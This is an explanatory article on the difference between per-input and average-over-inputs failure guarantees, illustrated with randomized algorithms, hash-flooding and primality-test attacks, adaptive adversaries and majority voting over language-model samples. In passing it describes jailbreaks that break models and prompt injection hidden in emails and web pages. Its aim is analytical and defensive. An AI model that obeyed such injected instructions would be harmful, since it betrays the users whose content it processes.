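# Probability over a system's own randomness and probability over its inputs

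## Two meanings of "fails one time in a million"

A probabilistic guarantee is a promise that a system will fail no more than a stated fraction of the time. Engineers make such promises about spam filters, encryption, medical tests and, more recently, chatbots. To interpret the fraction, a reader needs to know where the randomness comes from, and in a computer system there are usually two possible sources. The system may make random choices while it runs, as a card game does when it shuffles, or the randomness may be in which inputs it receives. "It fails one time in a million" could mean that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it is run, or that one input in a million fails every time.

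The two meanings are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because a service that answers a billion requests will have about a thousand failures either way. The difference matters once somebody wants to cause a failure and can choose the inputs.

### The two guarantees written out

Computer scientists call the random choices that a system makes for itself its internal randomness, or its coins. A secret key that a program picks at random consists of coins, and so does the series of random draws by which a chatbot selects its words. Write A for the system, x for the input and r for the coins in one run. Together x and r determine the outcome, and the two promises are:

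- *Per-input guarantee*: for every input x, Pr over r [A(x, r) fails] ≤ δ
- *Distributional guarantee*: Pr over x drawn from D [A(x, r) fails] ≤ ε

Here δ and ε are small numbers such as one in a million, and D is a probability distribution over the inputs that could arrive. If the system in the second line also flips coins, the probability in that line is over both x and r.

This distinction matches the older one between worst-case and average-case analysis. Worst-case analysis judges a system by the input on which it does worst, while average-case analysis judges it by its average performance over all inputs, weighted by D. A per-input guarantee is a worst-case statement about inputs that averages only over the coins. Researchers on randomized algorithms (programs that flip coins as they run) are so used to this that they often omit "for every input". LAMSADE's *Introduction to Randomized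 Algorithms*, a set of university lecture slides, notes that a theorem that an algorithm succeeds "with high probability" carries an implied "for any input".

The weakness of averaging over inputs is that it depends on the input distribution D. According to the lecture notes in the University of Illinois' *Randomized Algorithms* (2010), people rarely know how likely any particular input is, and most real data does not look random at all.

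### A thousand bad cells in a table of a million

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible inputs and its internal randomness has 1,000 equally likely outcomes. A table with a row for each input and a column for each random outcome has a million cells. If 1,000 of those cells are failures and every input is equally likely, the average failure rate is 0.1%, wherever the failures are in the table.

If all the marks are in one row, 999 inputs never fail and one always does, so an attacker who finds that input can break the system at will. If the marks instead lie along the diagonal, one in each row and one in each column, every input fails 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who searches for the worst input does no better than someone who picks one at random.

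| Where the 1,000 failures sit | Average failure rate | Attacker's best chance, coins unknown | Attacker's best chance, coins known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one row | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One per row, along the diagonal | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| One per row, all in one column | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column of the table shows that the per-input guarantee protects only against an attacker whose choice of input cannot depend on the coins. On the diagonal, an attacker who learns that the coins came out as string 417 can enter input 417 to make the system fail. Theorists call whoever picks the input to cause failure the *adversary*. An oblivious adversary has to choose without any information about the coins. An adaptive adversary can look at earlier outputs first, which is harmless if the system draws fresh coins for every run but dangerous if it reuses them.

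Putting the failures in a single column also satisfies the per-input guarantee, but then no input fails on 999 of 1,000 draws and every input fails on the remaining one.

Even when every input has a small failure probability and the system draws fresh randomness on each attempt, an attacker can keep trying. A thousand attempts at 0.1% each succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A million attempts at one in a million each also give about 63%. A per-input failure probability δ therefore has to be compared with the number of attempts an attacker can make. This is why cryptographers require δ to be so small that failure remains unlikely over any feasible number of attempts.

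### What each guarantee implies about the other

A per-input guarantee implies a distributional one for free. Let p(x) be the chance, over the coins, that input x fails. The average failure rate under D is the sum of D(x)·p(x) over all inputs. If every p(x) is at most δ, that sum is at most δ times the sum of the D(x), which is δ. The argument never uses any property of D, so it holds for every distribution at once, as long as the inputs arrive independently of the coins. (If they do not, the diagonal table is the counterexample.)

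The University of Waterloo course notes *Definitions* prove a sharper version for the running cost of a randomized algorithm: the highest average cost over all possible input distributions equals the cost on the single worst input. The average cost over a distribution can't exceed the cost on the worst input, and a distribution that puts all its weight on that input reaches it. Applied to failures instead of costs, this means that a single system that meets a distributional guarantee for every distribution also has a per-input guarantee.

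The converse is false, as the one-row table shows. But a bound on the average still gives a weaker bound on each input. If the sum of D(x)·p(x) over all inputs is at most ε, then no single term can exceed ε, so p(x) ≤ ε/D(x). For example, if ε is one in a million, an input that makes up 1% of traffic fails at most one time in 10,000. For an input whose share of traffic is below one in a million, the bound exceeds 1, so it is no constraint.

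For a system that takes free text, nearly every possible input is so rare that the system could fail on it every time and still have a failure rate of one in a million over all inputs. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens. At most a million of these strings can each make up one in a million or more of the inputs.

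### What a statistical learning guarantee covers

Machine learning's guarantees concern probability over inputs. The standard formal model is "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. In this model, ε bounds the chance that the learned rule is wrong on a new input drawn from D. The other parameter, δ, bounds the chance that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the learned rule's error exceeds ε, so it is not a probability over the system's own coins. The textbook draft by Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz illustrates δ with a newcomer to an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, who happens to taste only bad ones and concludes that all papayas are bad. They also prove how much data is enough when the learner chooses from a finite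 list of candidate rules, one of them perfect. A rule with error above ε agrees with all m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm), and adding this up over the list gives m ≥ ln(number of rules/δ)/ε. For a million candidate rules, an ε of 0.1% and a δ of one in a million, about 27,600 examples are enough. The learned rule can still be wrong every time on an input whose probability is below one in a thousand.

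Valiant's guarantee holds for any distribution D, but it is not a per-input guarantee, which would require the same rule to work for all distributions simultaneously. The learner's examples come from the same D that later tests the rule, as Servedio stresses, so each D gets its own rule. If D put all its weight on one awkward input, the learner would have seen that input, with its correct answer, in every training example. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses a different distribution after training.

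### Where the randomness in a language model comes from

A language model contains a lot of randomness from sources that enter at different times, but very little of it works like the coins in the per-input guarantee.

The developer draws the training randomness once. It includes the network's random starting values, the order of the training data, and the choice of that data. The weights are then fixed for every user, so training picks one column of the table and all users get that column. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied small models that developers had pretrained several times on the same data and then given the same safety training. They compared which adversarial prompts broke each model. Copies that shared a pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts, while copies from separate runs overlapped noticeably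 less. Repeating a run from its own seed (the number that sets its starting values and data order) did not reproduce the original model's weak spots. This is a little like the diagonal table, because nobody can name all the bad inputs before training. But the overlap between runs was still large, and an attacker can find bad inputs by probing the finished model, without having to predict them in advance.

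A language model samples tokens afresh for every response. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. Token i gets probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens, where T is the *temperature*. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. With these scores fixed, the agent denies the request about 0.1% of the time at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

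The draw normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed, so anyone who fixes the seed and everything else about the computation gets the same text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that lets a user set the seed for each request, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Commercial providers may offer less control. Callers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 can no longer set the temperature, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

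The slowdown comes from removing a third kind of randomness, which arises from the hardware and the way servers use it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently in a different order. After the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. This noise could be counted as part of the system's own randomness, but it is a poor basis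 for a δ because it isn't drawn from a known distribution and an attacker can add to the traffic.

With the weights fixed, each prompt x has its own *per-prompt failure probability* p(x), the chance that a sampled response to that prompt is a failure. This is the average along one row. Sampling guarantees only that p(x) exists. The designer of a randomized algorithm makes it spread failures evenly across inputs, but nobody designed a model's sampling to do this, so p(x) may be 0 on one prompt, 3% on the next and 100% on another. Values strictly between 0 and 100% are common enough to matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped between samples of the same prompt at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1. The rate was still 7.8% at temperature 0, where token sampling cannot be the cause but server noise might be. *Estimating Tail Risks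 in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticizes safety tests for trying many different prompts but often sampling only one response to each, which means they mostly measure variation between prompts and hardly any within a single prompt.

### Who picks the input

Which guarantee is more useful depends on where the inputs come from. If they come from ordinary users, a distributional guarantee is often the sensible choice. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, receives a fairly steady mix of handwriting, and hardly anyone gains from a misdirected letter. But even then, if the failures are concentrated on a few inputs, the same people are affected every time, and someone whose handwriting the machine cannot read will not be helped by posting the letter again.

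If an attacker chooses the inputs, a system's safety depends on whether a search could find any bad ones, rather than on how common they are. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that the rarity of dangerous inputs is no reassurance when something is optimizing against a system, because the optimizer will look for them. When a random process does the selecting, frequency is what matters, and the essay accuses AI safety researchers of confusing the two situations. Its example of a random process is training, which is not trying to produce a harmful model, so harmful models matter in proportion to how likely training is to produce them. A finished model that is harmful, however, may well be trying to cause harm. The essay also gives the cryptographer's reason for assuming an attacker even where there probably isn't one, which is that an encryption method that works when somebody reads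 every message also works when nobody does, but the reverse does not hold.

The third possibility is that another program supplies the input. This is now routine, since language models read web pages, emails and the output of other software on their users' behalf. The user picks the task, but a stranger may have written half of the text. Attackers exploit this with *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in content that the model will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and that existing defences try to add one. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's December 2025 warning that such attacks may never be fully preventable. An email assistant's developer may accurately measure its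 failure rate on a large sample of last year's emails, but that rate applies to emails whose senders mostly did not know that the assistant would read them.

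## Randomized algorithms that work on every input

A programmer usually can't control which inputs a program receives, but can control its random choices. This control is enough to get a guarantee for each input.

### Sorting with a random pivot

Quicksort, which Tony Hoare devised in 1959, sorts a list by picking one element, the pivot, and comparing every other element with it. Smaller elements go to the left and larger ones to the right, and the program then sorts each side the same way. A pivot near the median splits the list roughly in half. If the pivot is the smallest element, one side is empty and the other is only one element shorter than the original list.

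Suppose the program always takes the first element as its pivot. On a list that is already in order, the first element is always the smallest, so the program makes (n−1) + (n−2) + … + 1 = n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million elements. On a randomly shuffled list of the same length, the average is only about 25 million. A distributional guarantee for shuffled lists would reflect only that average, even though sorted lists are common and an attacker can easily send one.

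Suppose quicksort picks each pivot uniformly at random from n elements ranked from smallest to largest. The elements of rank i and j, where i < j, stay in the same sublist until the program picks a pivot whose rank is between i and j inclusive. If that pivot is one of the two, the program compares them. Otherwise, they go into different sublists and are never compared. Each of the j−i+1 ranks is equally likely to be picked first, so the program compares the pair with probability 2/(j−i+1). Summing over all pairs gives an expected number of comparisons below 2n ln n.

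This calculation doesn't depend on the list's starting order, so the expected number of comparisons is about 25 million for every order, including a sorted list. A run can still be slow if it happens to pick the smallest element every time, but nobody can make that happen by choosing the list.

### Checking a matrix product

Quicksort always sorts correctly, so a failure there just means a slow run. Coin flips can also protect against wrong answers. Suppose someone supplies three n × n matrices A, B and C and claims that C = AB. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check. It picks a vector r by flipping a fair coin for each entry, 0 or 1, then computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. These three matrix-vector products take about 3n² multiplications in total.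 For n = 10,000 that is 300 million instead of a trillion.

A correct product always passes, since A(Br) equals (AB)r. If the product is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry D_ij. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i, which is the sum of D_ik·r_k over all k. Given the values of all the coins except r_j, the other terms of this sum add up to a fixed number s, so the total is s if r_j is 0 and s + D_ij if r_j is 1. These two totals differ, so at most one of them is zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and further rounds with fresh coins lower this probability.

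The bound is the same for a C with one wrong entry and for a wrong C that somebody designed to pass the check. It also doesn't depend on where C came from, so C could be the output of a neural network that nobody understands.

The guarantee depends on r being secret. Suppose r begins with two 1s and whoever writes C knows this. They can add 1 to the first entry of some row of the true product and subtract 1 from the second. The errors cancel in Cr, so the wrong matrix is certain to pass.

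### Testing whether a number is prime

Cryptographic software needs primes with hundreds of digits. Factoring numbers of that size is impractical, so the software checks for properties that every prime has. Fermat's little theorem gives one such property. If n is prime, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, for every base a from 1 to n−1. The Fermat test picks a base at random and rejects n if the remainder is anything else. Most composite numbers fail for at least half of the bases.

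The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561, a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561 for every base a that shares no factor with 561. So 561 passes for 320 of the 560 bases and fails for the other 240, which share a factor with it. When a Carmichael number's prime factors are all very large, almost no base shares a factor with it, so it passes for almost every base.

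The Fermat test is nearly useless on Carmichael numbers, but there are only 43 of them below a million, so the test is very accurate on numbers chosen at random from that range. As with the one-row table, this accuracy is an average over inputs, even though the test makes new random choices on every run. A randomized algorithm has a per-input guarantee only if someone proves that no input makes it fail for most of its random choices.

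There is such a proof for the Miller-Rabin test, which dates from the late 1970s. The test also uses the fact that if the square of a number leaves remainder 1 on division by a prime n, the number must leave remainder 1 or n−1. The program writes n−1 as 2^e·d with d odd, computes a^d, and squares the result repeatedly until it reaches a^(n−1). If n is prime, the sequence of remainders either starts at 1 or contains n−1 before it reaches 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders begin 263, 166, 67, 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560 but its square leaves remainder 1, 561 can't be prime. Only 10 of the 560 bases fail to show that 561 is composite.

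Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that every odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so this test has no equivalent of the Carmichael numbers. Forty rounds with independent random bases lower the bound on the probability that a composite passes to (1/4)^40 = 2^−80, the usual target in cryptography.

### Hash tables without a secret

All of these proofs fix the input and average over the coins, which is valid only if the coins are independent of the input. If an adversary chooses the input, the coins must therefore be unpredictable, and the adversary must not see them before committing to an input. The program must also draw the coins from the whole range that the proof assumes. Widely used software has violated each of these conditions.

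A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly. A hash function turns each item into a number that selects one of many buckets. Items in the same bucket form a list, which the program searches whenever it looks for one of them. If n items are spread over enough buckets, the lists stay short. If they all land in one bucket, inserting them takes about n²/2 steps.

For decades most programs used a fixed, public hash function and relied on their inputs being spread out across the hash values. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) searched for half an hour on a slow computer and found 46 eight-letter strings that the programming language Perl's hash function sent to zero. Any string made by joining these also hashes to zero, so joining them in threes gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding strings of 24 letters. Perl 5.6.1 needed 6,506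 seconds to insert some 90,000 of them into a hash table. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, took under two seconds for the same strings.

They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors a network for intruders. Bro processed 64,000 random packets in 0.86 minutes, but took 44.5 minutes to process 64,000 packets chosen for the attack. On a live network, a stream of attack packets sent at less than dial-up modem speed made Bro drop 71% of its traffic, so a second attack could go unnoticed.

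A better fixed function would not have solved this, because there are more possible strings than buckets. Every function therefore sends many strings to the same bucket, and the attacker can search for them in advance. Crosby and Wallach tried MD5, a cryptographic hash function, and still found about five bucket collisions per second in a table with 512,000 buckets.

The fix is to choose the hash function at random from a large family when the program starts. Larry Carter and Mark Wegman introduced *universal* families in 1979. In such a family, any two different inputs collide with probability at most a small ε, taken over the random choice of function. Their construction picks random numbers c, a₁, a₂, … below a large prime p, and hashes a string with characters x₁, x₂, … to the remainder of c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … on division by p. The proof resembles the one for Freivalds' check. Suppose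 two strings differ at position i, and the program has already drawn every random number except a_i. Because p is prime, exactly one of the p possible values of a_i makes the strings collide, so the probability is 1/p. Reducing the result to a bucket number raises this to roughly 1 divided by the number of buckets. In a table with 131,072 buckets, an attacker who doesn't know the random numbers can send any 90,000 strings, and each will share its bucket with fewer than one other on average.

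Another option is a keyed function that looks random to anyone without the key. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, designed a fast one and proposed that hash tables switch to it.

The problem still recurs. A 2025 release of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, hashed strings with a secret seed, but attackers could generate collisions without knowing the seed, according to *CVE-2025-27209 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes a related flaw that Node.js fixed in March 2026. The JavaScript engine in Node.js, V8, hashed strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234", without a seed, so a request of about 2 MB could hang a powerful laptop for half a minute.

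One of the first repairs the engineers considered was to multiply the number by a secret odd number, add another secret, and keep the last 24 bits. An attacker can't predict where this will send 1234, but in a table with 32,768 slots, 1234 and 34002 collide whatever the secrets are. They differ by 32,768, so after the multiplication they differ by a multiple of 32,768 and land in the same slot. The formula resembles Carter and Wegman's, but it works modulo a power of two instead of a prime, which removes the guarantee. The engineers moved to several rounds of secret multiplications and bit shifts, which did well in statistical tests but don't come with a bound on ε. Cheung says the design also relies on attackers being unable to see the hash values.

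### Primality tests with predictable bases

The Miller-Rabin bound assumes random bases, so it doesn't apply to a library that generates them badly. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examines how widely used cryptographic libraries test numbers that an attacker may have supplied. An attacker would do this to break Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret by doing arithmetic modulo a public prime. The messenger Telegram, for instance, lets its server supply the number. If the number is actually a suitable composite and the users' software accepts it as prime, whoever built it can work out their secret.

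GNU GMP, a popular library for large-number arithmetic, started its random number generator from the same state in every test, so the bases depended only on the number under test and the attacker could compute them. The researchers generated composites of the form (2x+1)(4x+1), where x is odd and both factors are prime. About a quarter of the bases pass for numbers of this form, which is the largest share the theorem allows. Each candidate therefore had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all 15 of its bases, and the researchers kept generating candidates until one did. The search took 33,885 core-hours, or just under four years on a single processor core. It produced a 1,024-bit composite that passes 15 rounds, GMP's recommended minimum, on every computer and every run.

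JSBN, a JavaScript library, picked its bases at random, but only from the 168 primes below 1,000. Researchers built a 4,279-bit composite that passes the test with all 168, so no number of rounds will show that it is composite.

OpenSSL made a different mistake by confusing the two kinds of guarantee. Its bases were properly random, and its documentation gave a failure rate below 2^−80, but it ran only two rounds on numbers of 1,300 bits or more, a count taken from a table of average-case results. Two rounds are enough when a program generates its own primes, because a large random composite is very unlikely to pass even one. But if an attacker supplies the worst composite, it passes both rounds with probability 1/16.

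| Library | Source of the bases | Documented failure rate | Failure rate the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | Generator with a constant starting state | (1/4)^t for t rounds | 100% for t up to 15 |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | The first t entries of a fixed list of primes | (1/4)^t | 100% |
| JSBN 1.4 | Random choice among 168 primes | Below (1/2)^t | 100% |
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | Random, but too few rounds | Below 2^−80 | 1/16 |
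| Bouncy Castle C# 1.8.2 | Random, rounds set by the caller | At most (1/2)^t | (1/4)^t |

In the last row, the attacker did no better than the theorem's bound. This result doesn't make the library safe in every use, because its own check of Diffie-Hellman numbers ran only one round.

Albrecht and colleagues recommend a test called Baillie-PSW, which combines one Miller-Rabin round in base 2 with a test built on a different property of primes. Nobody has found a composite that passes it, and there are none below 2^64. But nobody has proved that larger ones don't exist, and the number theorist Carl Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that there are infinitely many. Because the test uses no randomness, anyone who found one could use it against every installation. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson instead propose a function with a guarantee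 that covers all inputs. It takes only the number to be tested, so developers can't ask for too few rounds.

### When inputs depend on earlier outputs

In the attacks on hash tables and primality tests, the adversary prepared everything in advance. But many programs run for a long time and publish results as they go, which can gradually reveal their random choices. Researchers have studied this most closely for streaming algorithms, which summarize a long sequence of items without enough memory to store it.

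The traditional analysis assumes an oblivious adversary, who can pick the worst possible stream but must pick all of it before the algorithm makes any random choices. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a game against an adaptive adversary. In each round the adversary chooses the next item, then sees the algorithm's current answer before choosing again. The adversary wins if any answer is wrong. A database user who looks at each result before deciding on the next update is adaptive in the same sense, even without any malicious intent.

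Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give a simple attack on random sampling. A program receives a stream of numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps each with some fixed probability. If the stream is chosen in advance, the median of a large enough sample is close to the median of the stream. An adaptive adversary instead sends 0.5 and checks whether the program kept it. If so, the adversary picks all later numbers from the upper half, and if not, from the lower half. It then does the same with the midpoint of each remaining interval. Every kept number is smaller than all later numbers and every discarded number is larger, so the final sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, with probability 1.

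Every coin in this attack was fair, and the adversary saw none of them ahead of time. What broke was independence, because later inputs depended on earlier coins. (The attack needs an extra binary digit of precision in each round, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues report that sampling is otherwise quite robust if the sample is slightly larger.)

Other algorithms are more fragile. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy devised an algorithm that estimates the sum of the squares of the item counts, which measures how unevenly a stream is spread over its items. The algorithm gives every possible item a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds an item's sign to a single counter each time the item arrives. The square of the counter is correct on average, since a sign times itself is 1 and the product of two different items' signs averages 0. To reduce the error, the algorithm averages the squares of t such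 counters.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues defeat it with an adversary that sees only the estimate. The adversary begins with many copies of one item, then sends a new item once, which raises the true sum by exactly 1. If the estimate rises by less than 1, the new item tends to push the counters towards zero, and the adversary sends a second copy. If it rises by more, the adversary moves on to the next item, and if it rises by exactly 1, the adversary flips a coin to decide. The stream fills with items that push the counters towards zero while the true sum keeps growing. After a number of items proportional to t, the estimate is below half the true value with probability at least 9/10. Adding counters makes the attack proportionally longer but doesn't prevent it.

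A deterministic algorithm would be immune because it has no coins to leak, but for this problem it would need memory proportional to the number of possible items. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found methods that need less memory. One is to run several copies of the algorithm with separate coins and publish a rounded answer from one of them. The program repeats that answer until the true value has changed noticeably, then discards the copy and takes the next answer from a fresh one. Each copy reveals something about its coins only when the program is done with it. This works because a sum that can only grow doesn't change noticeably very often. If it ends at a trillion, it has doubled at most about 40 times. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) instead hides the algorithm's coins using differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without giving away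 individual records.

Streams that also allow deletions are harder, because the adversary can make the sum go up and down as often as it likes. Linear sketches, which include the signed counters, need a very large memory to withstand an adaptive adversary on these streams. Woodruff and Zhou present a different algorithm that can do so using memory that grows only polynomially in the inverse of the permitted error and the logarithm of the number of possible items. They also consider an adversary who can see the algorithm's entire internal state, including its coin flips. Against that adversary, no algorithm can in general estimate the sum of squares in small memory.

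## Repeating a computation to reduce error, and why language model errors persist

If a randomized algorithm is right more often than not on every input, running it enough times with fresh randomness and combining the answers can make the chance of error as small as the user likes. Computer scientists call this *amplification*. It can reduce the chance of error from 1/3 to 2^−128, the chance of guessing a 128-bit secret key on the first try. Users of language models do something similar when they ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others, because only some of a model's errors come from random sampling.

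### Taking a majority vote

Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions, and on every input its chance p of giving the wrong answer is at most 1/3. If we run it k times with independent coin flips and take the majority answer, that answer can be wrong only if at least half of the runs are wrong.

The majority can be wrong only if at least k/2 of the k results are wrong. A particular sequence with i wrong results has probability p^i·(1−p)^(k−i). Since p is smaller than 1−p, this is at most (p(1−p))^(k/2) when i is at least k/2. There are 2^k sequences in total, so those with at least k/2 wrong results have a combined probability of at most 2^k·(p(1−p))^(k/2), which equals (4p(1−p))^(k/2). For p = 1/3 that is (8/9)^(k/2), which is at most e^(−k/18) because 1−x is never more than e^(−x).

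If each run has an error rate of 1/3, the bound on the probability that the majority is wrong halves with about every 12.5 extra runs, so it reaches 2^−128 after about 1,600. Repetition works for any error rate below 1/2, but the number of runs needed rises steeply near 1/2. For k runs with error rate p, the bound is e^(−k(1−2p)²/2), so at an error rate of 49% it takes about 444,000 runs to reach 2^−128. At exactly 1/2, the answers carry no information. Above 1/2, more runs make the majority more likely to be wrong.

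Some algorithms err in only one direction and need far fewer runs. The Miller-Rabin test never reports a prime as composite, so a single "composite" result proves the number composite and no vote is needed. Its error probability is at most 1/4 per round, and so at most 2^−128 after 64 rounds.

### One string of coins for every input

With enough repetition, a program can even use the same coin flips for every input of a given length. Suppose it repeats the algorithm enough times that the majority answer is wrong with probability at most 2^−(n+1) on each n-bit input, which takes about 12.5(n+1) runs. Write the coin flips for all these runs as one long string. For any one input, at most a fraction 2^−(n+1) of the possible strings give a wrong answer. Adding this up over all 2^n inputs (a step called the union bound) shows that at most 2^n × 2^−(n+1) = 1/2 of the strings fail on at least one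 input. So at least half of the strings, which are the columns in the table of inputs and coin outcomes, give the right answer on every n-bit input.

This is Adleman's theorem, which Leonard Adleman published in 1978 for algorithms with one-sided error. For every input length, some fixed string turns the randomized algorithm into a deterministic one that is never wrong on inputs of that length. The proof does not show which strings work, and each input length needs its own.

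A string picked at random is good with probability at least 1/2, and extra runs quickly raise that to near certainty. For example, there are fewer than 2^1024 numbers of 1,024 bits, and each composite passes the Miller-Rabin test on 576 random bases with probability at most (1/4)^576, or 2^−1152. The chance that even one composite passes is therefore below 2^−128. A developer could pick 576 random bases once and publish them in the source code, and there would almost certainly be no composite that passes for an attacker to find. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the bases, unlike the guarantees for hash tables and ordinary Miller-Rabin, which depend on the attacker not knowing the random choices. GMP's 15 predictable bases and JSBN's 168 small primes were far too few for this argument to apply.

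### Two models with 90% accuracy

Both arguments require that the chance of error on each input is below one half, and that the error comes from the coin flips, so that a new run is a new chance to get the answer right. Monier and Rabin proved this for the Miller-Rabin test. For a language model, the usual evidence is a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), which is an average over questions.

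Two hypothetical models answer yes-or-no questions. The coin-flip model has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any prompt. The blind-spot model always errs on the same 10% of prompts and on no others. Both score 90% on a benchmark. If each model answers every question 25 times and we take the majority answer, the coin-flip model gets a question wrong only when at least 13 of its 25 answers are wrong. The chance of that is the sum of C(25,i)·0.1^i·0.9^(25−i) for i from 13 to 25, or about 1.6 in ten million, where C(25,i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of 25. The blind-spot model gives 25 wrong answers to each of its bad prompts, so its error rate stays at 10%.

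Voting can also increase the error rate. Suppose a model errs 60% of the time on one prompt in six and never errs on the rest. It is also 90% accurate, but with 25 votes its error rate rises to 14%, and with more votes it approaches one in six.

| Model | Error rate with one answer | Error rate with 25 votes | Chance of two wrong answers in two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 10% of the time on every prompt | 10% | 0.000016% | 1% |
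| Always errs on the same 10% of prompts | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Errs 60% of the time on one prompt in six | 10% | 14% | 6% |

As the last column shows, asking every question twice is enough to tell the three models apart.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer leads each of them by 30 points. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer loses by 20 points. In general, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the accuracy of voting among samples from one model converges to the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. With enough votes, the result is almost always the model's most common answer, so almost no randomness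 remains and any remaining errors recur on the same questions.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several people separately write their own version of a program, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. Running one ordinary program many times on the same input wouldn't help, because it would give the same output each time. The fresh randomness comes from having a different person write each version.

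Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

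Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle at the middle point was 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students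 named much the same parts as difficult.

The experiment covered a single small program and doesn't show that voting is useless. Knight and Leveson conclude that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton later argued that such systems can still bring useful gains when failures aren't independent.

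### Asking one model many times

*Self-consistency* means sampling many answers from a language model and taking the most common one. Unlike Knight and Leveson's programs, a language model can sample its answers at random, so repetition could in principle help a lot. How much it helps depends on how unevenly the errors are spread over the questions.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model was sampled 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Even if every question were equally hard for a model, its measured accuracy would vary a little between questions by chance. The actual variation was 25.5 times as large for Qwen and 17.1 times as large for Llama. Qwen was right at most 5% or at least 95% of the time on 45 of the questions,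 and Llama on 37. If the questions were equally hard, there would be almost no such questions.

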